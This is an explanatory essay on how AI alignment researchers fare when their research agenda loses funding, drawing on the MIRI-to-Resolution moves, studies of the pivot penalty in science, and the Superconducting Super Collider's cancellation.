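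Demski still had no funding that August. Several people inside and outside MIRI had said it would be better to continue much the same research than to switch, so Demski mainly expected to stay in agent foundations. Demski set up a page for monthly donations but didn't count on it as a main source of income. At first, the largest option was $50 a month. One reader suggested adding a $10,000 option, which would pay for a full-time researcher. A $500 option followed and somebody promptly took it, but it would take 20 such donors to raise $10,000. Demski had also grown tired of highly secretive work at MIRI, which gives a new employer or funder very little to judge, and planned to publish more.

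The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was one attempt to give agent foundations researchers a new place to work. MATS's page lists Demski as a research scientist there. According to a copy of its grant list on Longterm Wiki, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $79,000 in 2025 for an AFFINE project called Algorithm Design. That amount might pay one researcher for a year.

By 2026 AFFINE's most visible work was a month-long seminar for 30 participants on the hardest open problems in alignment, with Demski and Kaarel Hänni among the mentors. AFFINE complains that funders reward clear results and that most training programs demand them within months, which steers newcomers toward easier problems. Its later funding request describes plans for a second seminar, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub to support several research organizations. None of this yet provides permanent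 jobs for a whole team.

The team that Demski and Scott Garrabrant joined at Resolution in 2026 also includes Hänni and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. They joined with reservations. Gillen worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research might help make AI more capable, and does not want the team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Researchers with more employers to choose from might not have had to make that compromise.

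The two years between MIRI and Resolution do not prove that the team's skills were worthless elsewhere, since some members may have passed up better-paid work because they cared about the problem. Their mathematics can also interest people who have no view on AI risk. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) used information theory to explain why different neural networks, and people, might arrive at similar concepts. A mathematics institute published the talk, which suggests that other mathematicians are interested in the work but not that they would hire someone to do it.

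### From Timaeus and UK AISI to Resolution

Resolution's founders got a backer much faster. They launched the organization in June 2026 as Sequent. Two weeks later, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* announced that it had been renamed Resolution because a startup that checks software and proofs was already called Sequent. Some of the founders came from UK AISI's alignment team, where Irving had worked on scalable oversight, and the others came from Timaeus.

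The two groups had worked together before, and Resolution argues that their skills complement each other. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, but it can't determine what behavior to aim for. Scalable oversight might supply that aim, but it works poorly unless researchers know which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. If this is right, each group's specialized knowledge is more valuable when combined with the other's.

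The founders changed employers but kept their research agendas. According to Resolution, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million grant only six weeks after their first conversation.

Daniel Murfet's earlier move from pure mathematics to Timaeus is better evidence that a skill can cross between subjects, because he put algebraic geometry to a new use. Philosophers can now make a similar move. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* accepts applicants with no publications on alignment if they can explain why they are changing direction, and pays from $236,000. These moves are all into alignment, so they show that the field can use outside skills, but they don't show whether a mathematician or philosopher could return to their old field after five years on an alignment agenda.

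Timing also explains much of the contrast with MIRI's team. When Demski looked for funding in 2024, almost nobody was offering it for agent foundations. Two years later, the organization that took in the researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI also hired Demski. Demski's skills had probably changed much less than the number of people willing to pay for them. A measure of how well agent foundations skills transfer would have been far lower in August 2024 than in late 2026, and it could drop again if Resolution's only funder lost interest.

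New specialists have gained less. Resolution wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, although Gillen's team hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist* lists duties at Resolution ranging from complexity theory and learning theory to designing experiments and automating research. Someone who has just learned one of these theories and little else would struggle to do all of this work.

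### What automation does to each skill

AI now does much of the programming that researchers might hope to be hired to do elsewhere. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. On largely software tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

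Programmers with good judgment have benefited so far. Some frontier lab teams told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams are beginning to let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers get far more from these tools because they notice and correct bad designs, while junior engineers often accept output that someone later has to rewrite. In late 2025, the organizations MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Much of the progress that METR measured came after that forecast, so the fall may come sooner.

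When a general skill loses value everywhere, a researcher's outside option gets worse, even though leaving involves no greater loss than before. Suppose a researcher is worth 100 on the present agenda and 90 elsewhere, and AI takes over programming that accounted for 30 of each. The researcher is now worth 70 on the agenda and 60 elsewhere, so moving still means a loss of 10, but to a much worse job than before. Interpretability and evaluation researchers are the most exposed to this, because programming is so much of what other employers would hire them for.

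Theorists could gain from the same change. If AI can write and run the experiments, an employer has less reason to turn away a mathematician who is a weak engineer. Resolution is making a similar bet by giving theorists AI tools and engineering support.

But AI is getting better at mathematics too. Resolution's founders saw an opportunity in AI models' progress on research mathematics, including the recent disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures about distances between points. AFFINE expects AI to improve fastest on precisely stated problems whose answers are easy to check, and more slowly where researchers don't yet know how to pose the question. Demski told AFFINE that one recent Claude model had passed "some sort of tipping point" and made it possible to keep making progress.

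Agent foundations researchers could become more specialized as proving theorems takes less effort. Theorem proving is the part of their work that a university or another theory group would recognize most easily. The skill that remains, choosing definitions and framing questions about trust and agency, is harder for an outsider to value. A researcher could therefore become more productive on the agenda while having less to offer anyone else.

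Both MATS and AFFINE expect research judgment to become more valuable, though AFFINE has an incentive to think so because its purpose is to teach it. Resolution agrees that today's models lack the judgment of the best human researchers, who develop it through long experience and close mentoring. But it plans to record how its experts make decisions so that models can learn to make such decisions. METR already finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Good judgment may therefore help a researcher get another job for only a few more years.

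## What changing fields costs scientists, and when in a career

An alignment researcher who changes fields has to find a new employer and then do good work in the new area. Alignment research is too young to have much of a record of how often that succeeds. Other sciences have decades of publications, which economists have used to follow millions of people as they changed topics.

### The pivot penalty

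The largest such study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. It found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had.

To measure the distance, they counted how often each journal appeared in a paper's references, and how often it appeared in the references of everything the author had published in the previous three years. The size of the pivot is

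1 − (*new* · *old*) / (|*new*| × |*old*|)

where *new* and *old* are the two lists of counts. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A paper that draws on the same mix of journals as before scores 0, and one that draws only on journals new to the author scores 1.

Suppose an author's recent papers cite a machine learning journal 80 times and a statistics journal 60 times. A new paper cites the statistics journal 6 times and a philosophy journal 8 times. Only the statistics journal appears in both, so the pivot is 1 − (60 × 6) / (100 × 10) = 0.64. That is close to the 2020 median of 0.60 for ordinary papers, so even routine work often involves a sizable pivot by this measure. Hill and colleagues averaged the scores when a paper had several authors, and for patents they used technology codes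 instead of journals.

The researchers called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% for citations in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Average citations were about 30% above the norm for the field and year for the smallest pivots and about 55% below it for the largest. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the hit rate for patents fell from 8.0% for the smallest pivots to 3.8% for the largest.

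Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with that person's other papers, to test whether the gap in hit rates arises because better researchers stay closer to their previous work. A researcher's closest work was 2.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to be a hit, and the most distant work was 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is about three-quarters of the 5.2-point gap found without that comparison.

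The penalty has grown over the past five decades. In the 2024 version, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93% of 154 scientific fields, and the penalty grew over time in 88% of them. This fits the idea that researchers have to specialize more as knowledge accumulates, which leaves them less prepared to work outside their specialty.

Some of the penalty comes from losing a familiar audience. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, the penalty was about 28% less steep, so an unfamiliar audience can't be the whole explanation. Papers with large pivots tended to combine sources in unusual ways and drew less on the combinations that established work in the area relies on. The newcomers seem to have lacked the area's standard knowledge. Larger teams, new coauthors and grant funding did not remove the penalty.

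### Researchers pushed and pulled into new areas

Scientists choose most of their moves between fields, and they may move when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that changed scientists' plans.

When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it may have to find something else to work on. Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not written it. They compared them with researchers who published at a similar rate and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. According to the 2024 version of the study, after the retractions the average pivot rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and the hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the pivot rose by 0.037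 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. A much smaller test found changes in the same direction among psychologists who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate.

These are large losses for such small moves. If moving caused all of the damage, the loss per unit of distance would be roughly three or four times as large as it is among papers in general. Forced moves may be that much worse than voluntary ones. But a retraction probably also hurts these researchers in other ways, for instance by making their own earlier results look doubtful. An alignment researcher whose agenda rests on a discredited finding would face both a forced move and doubts about their earlier work.

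COVID-19 drew scientists into a new field instead. Nobody had studied the disease before 2020, yet by May of that year 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. The median pivot for these papers was 0.82. It was too early to count citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited papers in the past. COVID papers appeared in higher-scoring journals on average, but the advantage shrank as the pivot grew. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots scored lower on average than non-COVID papers with a median pivot or less.

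The pandemic is the weaker of the two tests because it affected all of science, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Hill and colleagues could still compare COVID papers with other papers that the same people published in 2020, and they found a smaller but still substantial penalty. Scientists already working near an urgent new topic benefit from it, but the pivot penalty can cancel most of that benefit for those who come from further away.

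### What citations miss

Citation counts leave out projects that never become papers. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If that two-thirds share applied to research in general, a project far from its author's earlier work would have about a 1.5% chance of becoming a hit, instead of 2.2%.

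Other measures of usefulness also fall with distance. In the 2024 version, the most distant papers were 43% less likely than the closest ones to be cited in a patent. The most distant patents added 29% less to the stock market value of the companies that owned them.

But the penalty is weak evidence about the rest of a career. The measure looks back only three years, so a researcher who moves and stays soon has a record in the new area, and later papers there count as small pivots. Dashun Wang, who led the study with Benjamin Jones, said in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone whose first attempt fails should give up or keep going.

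The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the 2024 version. The evaluator praised the paper's data and broad applicability but thought it had under-explored the benefits of pivoting (Kao and Reinstein 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The published supplement addresses some of these concerns. The penalty looks similar over two, five or ten years of citations, and it also appears when references are sorted into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. The benefits of pivoting are harder to measure with these data, because a field can gain from an outsider's work in ways that the outsider's citation count does not reflect.

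Findings on scientists who change topics often are also somewhat mixed. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) finds that frequent switchers have lower average impact over their careers, but that this difference disappears among scientists with similar past performance. Successful scientists are less likely to switch. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, since a scientist may do badly on the first paper after a big move and still have a good career.

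### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Scientists have reasons to stay in their field besides a lower chance of success if they move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money scientists would need to change fields. Myers looked at which scientists applied when the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, called for proposals on particular topics. The estimate accounts for scientists considering how many rivals will apply.

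The funder had to offer about four times as much money to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which is a fairly small change. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The fourfold increase would make the average project as attractive as the very similar one.

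Similarity to past work affected who applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The price of getting a scientist to change topics reflects more than lost skill. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, so a theorist who needs only a whiteboard and a laptop might move for much less. Some scientists may also like their present topic, and NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which tend to be topics that scientists find less appealing. But Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than repay the extra cost to the funder.

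Scientists also change fields without being paid to when their old field gets worse. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians, concentrated in certain specialties, came to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians tended to move away from the specialties that received the most newcomers. The extra competition seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to learn from their new colleagues.

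Borjas and Doran used a record of who wrote every mathematics paper over about 70 years. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on their research, unemployment among new doctorates from North American universities rose sharply at the same time. These graduates had the least invested in any specialty, but that helped little when there were too few jobs. The established mathematicians' moves don't show that they lost little by changing specialty, since moving may only have been better than staying.

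### Planck's claim about older scientists

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If age alone explained this, we could use researchers' ages to predict who would give up a failing agenda.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim on British scientists' response to Darwin's theory of evolution. Older scientists were somewhat more likely to resist it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. By contrast, Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, cite research showing that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones, perhaps because they had broader experience or less to lose.

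Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after a leading life scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Myers interprets these deaths as removing barriers to entry, such as competition or gatekeepers.

So Planck was partly right that a field can change when a star scientist dies. But the death removes an old colleague, an expert and a powerful incumbent at once, and the results suggest that the star's power mattered a lot. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected a hostile reception, even if the star would have been open to their ideas.

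A field can also open up while its leaders are still working. Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the deep learning revolution, which took off after a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams were slower to change topics. Those who kept their old topics published more papers, but their work had less impact after 2012. Most researchers made moderate changes, even though impact was higher still among those who moved further.

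This looks like the opposite of the pivot penalty. The most likely reason is that the old methods were losing value quickly, so staying became worse than arriving late. Bao and colleagues checked that the pattern could not be explained by deep learning's popularity or by unsuccessful researchers leaving. The people who saw where the field was going may still have been better researchers in other ways.

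### Why career stage might matter

Several things change together as a career goes on, and they make different predictions about who will move:

- If age itself makes people less open to new ideas, older scientists should resist even when they are secure and have only recently taken up their present topic.
- If accumulated expertise is what holds people back, those who have spent longest on a topic should move least, whatever their age.
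- If people care about the years left to recoup retraining, the youngest should move most and those near retirement least.
- If tenure matters, scientists with secure jobs should take more risks. Seniority can also discourage a move, because a senior scientist has more status to lose.

Data on scientists who moved into AI research help distinguish between some of these explanations. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), mid-career scientists were the most likely to move. Scientists who had spent longer in their current field were less likely to move, which supports the explanation from expertise. Those who were publishing a lot that year were also less likely to move, while those with a long gap in publications were more likely to. The number of years left in a career can't be the main influence here, because the youngest scientists would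 then have been the most likely to move. They may have held back because they could not risk a year without papers.

Accumulated expertise does not fully explain the disadvantage of changing fields, which appears before people have much expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to PhD programs do worse in admissions if they are changing discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Newcomers are therefore held back partly by a lack of training in the new subject and partly because the people there have no reason to trust them.

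Established scientists can also rely on a collaborator's reputation when they change fields. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* describes how the particle physicist Larry Abbott moved into neuroscience with no grants, students or reputation in the field. The neuroscientist Eve Marder mentored him, and publishing with her gave him legitimacy. Before he won a neuroscience grant, his old funder, the US Department of Energy, tolerated the switch.

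Specialization benefits scientists less as they gain experience. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that when a researcher becomes more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers get about 25% more citations, but that this advantage shrinks over a career. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years or so, and more than average afterwards. According to Briefly's *What's the best way to change research fields?*, a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists similarly found that frequent switching went with lower productivity early in a career and higher productivity later. It also found that scientists who switched topics introduced more new ideas.

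This doesn't mean scientists should wait 12 years to switch. Some beginners probably switch because their first topic is failing, and that failure, rather than the switch, explains their low output. Early exploration may also have benefits that take time to appear. According to the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama found that scientists who tried out topics early developed creative skills that still helped them more than ten years after they had switched.

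The evidence on tenure comes from a survey. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. People without a secure job apparently need more than a few extra years of money before they will gamble. (These were answers about imaginary grants, which may differ from what people would do with real ones.)

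A study of 12.5 million scientists, described by Pittwire (2026), found that as scientists aged, their papers became less likely to displace earlier research and more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. But scientists of the same age differ a lot. In *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), those who had explored many fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were early in theirs, although the generalists published less. That comparison covers only people whose careers lasted at least 40 years, so it leaves out those who quit earlier.

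Of the four explanations, age by itself has the weakest support. Expertise and job security both have some direct evidence. The effect of career years left is the hardest to isolate, because in most sciences the people with few years left are also the oldest and most experienced.

### How far this applies to alignment

Studying alignment researchers may eventually help with that last problem. A 30-year-old who expects AI to take over research within three years has about as long to benefit from retraining as a professor close to retirement. If young researchers who expect this refuse to retrain, their age and expertise may have little to do with their decision.

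Most of the results on late careers apply to almost nobody in alignment, where few people have spent 12 years on one agenda. The exceptions are mainly people like Daniel Murfet, who came to the field after a career in another subject. Short careers are becoming normal in other fields too. Taylor reports in *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* that half of those who enter a scientific discipline now leave within about five years, compared with 35 years in the 1960s.

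The size of the pivot penalty probably doesn't apply to alignment researchers either. Many moves between alignment agendas are much smaller than a move from virology to economics. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on sparse autoencoders, it could keep using the same models and much of the same code. Moving from agent foundations to interpretability would be a bigger change. Journal references would measure either move poorly, because so much alignment research appears outside journals.

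The machine learning researchers whom Bao and colleagues followed are a better comparison, since their field also changed quickly and rewarded conference papers over a few years. Their experience suggests that specialists on a declining agenda should worry less about what they would lose by moving and more about how fast their present skills are losing value. But these researchers had an obvious place to go, because deep learning clearly worked by the mid-2010s, while alignment researchers still disagree about which agendas work. Physicists who lost their project when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider had no obvious place to go, like researchers whose agenda loses its funding.

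Job security may be the most important difference. Many alignment researchers live on short grants or work for organizations that could close, and Myers and Tham's survey suggests that people without job security would not take more risks just because a grant lasted longer. Alignment researchers also have a reason to stick with what they already do well, since in models of learning by doing, each further year on a topic makes staying more attractive.

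## Where physicists went after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled

Most of the evidence on changing fields concerns scientists who moved one at a time. In October 1993, a specialized workforce lost its project all at once when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator under construction near Dallas. The SSC was designed to collide beams of protons in a 54-mile circular tunnel. Physicists hoped it would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had yet seen. The federal government and Texas had already spent about $2 billion on the project.

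The laboratory had a staff of 2,100 and sent out nearly 2,000 termination notices before Christmas, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists 2,595 people due for severance, but 415 of them worked at three companies' magnet factories. The severance package was 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued insurance, or about $30,000 a person.

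Most of these people were engineers, technicians and support staff. The laboratory itself employed only 150 to 200 physicists, depending on who was counting.

Many more physicists worked on the detectors, the building-sized instruments that would record the collisions. University groups designed these in large collaborations, and accounts from the time count the institutions involved, not the people. Hsu reports in *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* that about 100 institutions were helping to build one detector. Harvard had three physicists and four engineers devoted to the SSC, along with a large technical crew. If three physicists per institution was typical, about 300 worked on that detector, but this is only a guess.

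### The first two years

The US Department of Energy paid for help with finding new jobs, but its *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* lists only the expense, not the results. The best figures come from the press. *No Ph.D.s Need Apply* (Begley, Shackelford and Rogers, 1994) reported in December 1994 that 28% of the physicists who had lost their jobs were still unemployed. Of those who had found work, 55% were in high-energy physics, the field that uses such accelerators. Others had gone to pension funds, banks and brokerage houses. Overall, about 40% of the physicists were still in the field and 32% had other work. Only 2.4% of all American physicists had been unemployed the year before.

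A few weeks earlier, the journal *Science* had estimated that about half had found work outside the field, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* later described this as half the scientists leaving physics, which may be too strong. In Begley and colleagues' figures, 45% of those with jobs had left high-energy physics, but some of them may have moved to other areas of physics.

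Many young particle physicists leave the field even when no project is cancelled. *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that half of graduate students go on to temporary research posts in particle physics and half of those get permanent jobs in it, which leaves a quarter of the original students. The SSC's physicists had already passed through some of this selection, so we can't compare them directly with students. Still, the high unemployment is better evidence of harm from the cancellation than the number who changed fields.

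Other accelerator laboratories could hire only a few of the SSC's physicists. Fermilab, home of the country's flagship accelerator, planned to take 18 of the SSC's 150 high-energy physicists, according to John Peoples, who ran both Fermilab and the SSC's shutdown. That was only about one in eight, even though Fermilab used similar skills, knew the staff and had vacancies, with about 120 people due to leave within months.

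The other obvious destination was CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the SSC by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, notes that the SSC would have had nearly three times the LHC's collision energy. Still, the LHC could look for the Higgs boson, and American physicists turned to it within weeks. But a Harvard laboratory director told Hsu that the Europeans had largely decided who would do what, so there was limited room for newcomers. The United States took about four years to reach an agreement with CERN, judging from archive headlines in Physics Today's *What's left of the Superconducting Super Collider?* (2009).

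By 2013 nearly 1,500 US scientists, mostly from American universities, were working on the LHC's detectors. This shows that the field recovered. But most of these scientists were students or postdocs, who would have been children in 1993, so the figure does not show whether the SSC's own staff recovered too.

### Job security and skill

In the first few months after the cancellation, a physicist's employer probably mattered more than their skills. Many who had worked on the SSC were employed by a university or another national laboratory and kept their jobs. At Harvard, most professors could fall back on other projects, but the university had to lay off two engineers. The professors had safer posts, although engineering is arguably the more widely useful skill.

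Detector physicists with secure jobs could also wait for the LHC, where their knowledge of detectors was still useful. Ryszard Stroynowski had moved to Southern Methodist University in Dallas to work on the SSC, for which he led the design of an enormous detector magnet, and he stayed after the cancellation. According to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*, he later managed the design and construction of a major part of ATLAS, one of the LHC detectors that found the Higgs boson in 2012. Kaushik De, at another Texas university, developed a system for sharing the LHC's computing among sites around the world.

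Some physicists who could have followed the work to Europe didn't want to. Anthony Mann of Tufts University had worked full-time on SSC detectors and was less than three weeks from mass-producing parts when the project stopped. He planned to study neutrinos and the decay of particles in the atomic nucleus instead. He thought these subjects were less likely to produce a breakthrough, but he didn't want to travel constantly to Europe. His change of subject is therefore not evidence that his skills were no use at the LHC.

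The people who designed the accelerator itself had fewer places to go. In early 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, urged keeping about 100 of the scientists and engineers who knew most about the magnets and computers, at an estimated cost of $20 million to $30 million a year. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes the committee's warning that the chance to do this would last only a few months. The committee wanted these people because they knew how to use the site's equipment. This knowledge was specific in Becker's sense, and it lost much of its value once nobody wanted the equipment. Texas stopped funding the site in May 1995, and the laboratory's last physicist left in June.

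The longer-term record for accelerator specialists is also poor. Scientific American reports that the American Physical Society's division for the physics of particle beams had 361 fewer members in 2013 than in 1993, and that its share of the society's membership fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. Much else changed over those 20 years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the cancellation.

### Mathematics and computing

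The evidence on which skills helped people leave physics is almost entirely anecdotal. John McGill was an accelerator physicist, but he spent his last year at the SSC closing down its computers. Physics Today reports that some employers called him because of what he had learned about client-server systems, in which many desktop computers draw on a central one.

Jim Dunlea, a detector physicist, also ended up in computing, but he first had trouble "getting people to understand what you did and what skills you had". He eventually found a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist, and through it he began working at the investment company Fidelity in February 1994, four months after the vote. His skills were evidently useful outside physics, but it took a former physicist to recognize them. Acemoglu and Pischke describe this problem, in which a general skill doesn't raise a worker's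 outside wage because other employers can't see it.

George Yost had a harder time. He had helped lead one of the detector projects, and he helped run the SSC's library until his job ended in April 1995. He then taught himself Visual Basic, a programming language common in business, and hoped to support himself with contract work, though he still wanted a permanent job in physics.

Theorists seem to have moved into finance with relatively little retraining. *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Blyth, 2014) describes two Harvard roommates, both PhD students in theoretical physics, who joined a New York investment bank as the academic job market collapsed. Mann told Hsu that for physics graduates on Wall Street "the training carries over amazingly readily". Malcolm Duncan, a junior theorist, went to law school instead. AdjunctNation's *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics*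 (2001) reports that he had been running out of research ideas that experiments could test, and that his university was not giving tenured posts to theorists.

Many of the scientists who moved to finance in the early 1990s, whom Blyth calls the "SSC generation", had never worked on the SSC. Cuts to defense research after the Cold War and a surplus of new PhDs were also pushing physicists out. Stories about Wall Street may also give a false idea of where most physicists go. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* cites a study of students who trained on DELPHI, a detector at CERN. The study estimated that about half eventually left research, mostly for high-tech industry (24% of the whole group) and computing (16%), with another 7% going into business and 3% into management.

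General mathematics and programming skills probably transferred more easily than knowledge of one machine. Most of the physicists who found work outside the field seem to have done so through these skills, and the national committee valued knowledge of the magnets mainly for use at the site. But there are no figures that separate accelerator builders from detector physicists or theorists. The surveys also covered only physicists, so it is unclear what happened to the laboratory's full-time programmers and technicians, who may have found new jobs most easily.

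In the *Summary Report of the Topical Group on Career Pipeline and Development* (2022), former particle physicists reported that almost all the skills they had learned were valuable in their industry jobs. But such a survey is unlikely to include people who never found a suitable job. A skill can also be valuable in industry but worth less there than it was in physics.

### Senior and junior physicists

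Seniority helped some people a great deal. Fred Gilman, a theorist and the laboratory's deputy director, was the last physicist to leave, and he went to a named professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. Experienced people also took jobs that beginners might have had. The American Physical Society (APS) reported that about a quarter of physics research departments' hires in 1994 were experienced physicists from industry and the national laboratories.

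But senior people could also be stuck, as Yost was. New graduates had lower unemployment than the SSC's physicists. Begley and colleagues estimated 12% for new physics PhDs, while an AIP survey described in Physics Today found about 6% the winter after graduation. Graduates could take temporary research posts, which an established physicist with a family might refuse.

Many staff who owned homes near the laboratory also sold them at a loss, because so many people were selling at once that prices fell. Cas Milner, who had worked on the SSC for four years, lost all the equity in his Dallas house before taking a job on Wall Street. This switching cost came from moving to a place where one employer supported much of the local demand for housing, not from having specialized skills.

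### What physics lost

Nobody can say how much good research the departing physicists would have done. Physics also lost teams, because people who had learned to design magnets or detectors together went to different employers. The cancellation hurt theorists who stayed in physics too. An administrator in Harvard's physics department told Hsu that the department had written about 30 papers for the SSC in two and a half years, and that no machine could test them before the end of the century.

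The cancellation may also have put people off entering the field. *The Black Hole Case* quotes a particle physicist who said a decade later that graduate students were "staying away in droves" and that established researchers were moving to other subjects. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that counting only the people who lost jobs would understate the damage.

Other industries benefited from the physicists who left, though the benefit is hard to value. Blyth credits the SSC generation with building the mathematical models that let banks price complex financial contracts. The 2008 crisis then showed that many users had trusted such models too much. Physicists' skills may transfer well and earn them high salaries, yet do less good than they would have in physics.

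### Differences from an alignment agenda

Like the displaced workers economists study, the SSC's staff did not choose to leave, but they all looked for work at once and in a bad market. Weeks after the vote, Kirby and Czujko (1993) warned in *The Physics Job Market* that the country was producing far more physics PhDs than it had positions for. A physicist leaving alone in a better year would probably have done better than the 28% unemployment suggests. Closing a small alignment group puts far fewer people on the market, though they may be competing for only two or three suitable jobs.

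The reason for the closure also matters. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) found few claims in Congress that the SSC's science was flawed, and one leader of the effort to kill the project called it good science that the country could not afford. SSC physicists could therefore apply for jobs without having to defend their ideas. MIRI's agent foundations researchers were in a weaker position, because their leaders had lost hope that the work would produce results in time.

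Detector physicists also had the LHC, which was meant to answer many of the same questions, so their specialized knowledge could become valuable again. An alignment agenda with only one employer may have no such successor. Even if one appears, four years is a long wait for researchers who expect very powerful AI sooner.

Unlike accelerator builders, who can't continue without an accelerator, alignment theorists can work on an abandoned agenda with a small grant and a laptop. Interpretability researchers are somewhere in between, since they need computing power and access to models.

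Many of the physicists who left in 1994 could also rely on growing demand for programming skills. An alignment researcher who loses a job now would be competing with AI for programming work.

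## What frontier labs offer safety researchers

Alignment researchers who can run experiments on large AI models have much better job prospects than the SSC's physicists, who had too few potential employers. Frontier labs compete to hire these researchers and pay far more than most nonprofits do.

### Salaries posted in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus benefits and equity. In an earlier version of the listing, it offered $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range has risen by almost half.

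METR, a nonprofit, offers pay fairly close to that of frontier labs. Its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gives base pay of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. By summer 2026, a job board showed $286,000 to $503,000 for another METR post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

Pay is much lower at Timaeus, which uses a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000. It adds about 30% because its contractors get no health insurance or paid leave. Contractors earn $50 to $100 an hour, or $104,000 to $208,000 for working 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year. The contracts depend on grants that last six months to a year.

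For agent foundations, the nearest comparison is a training stipend. MATS, where Demski is a mentor, offered its summer 2026 fellows a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, along with housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Experienced theorists can earn much more at Resolution, which pays philosophers from $236,000.

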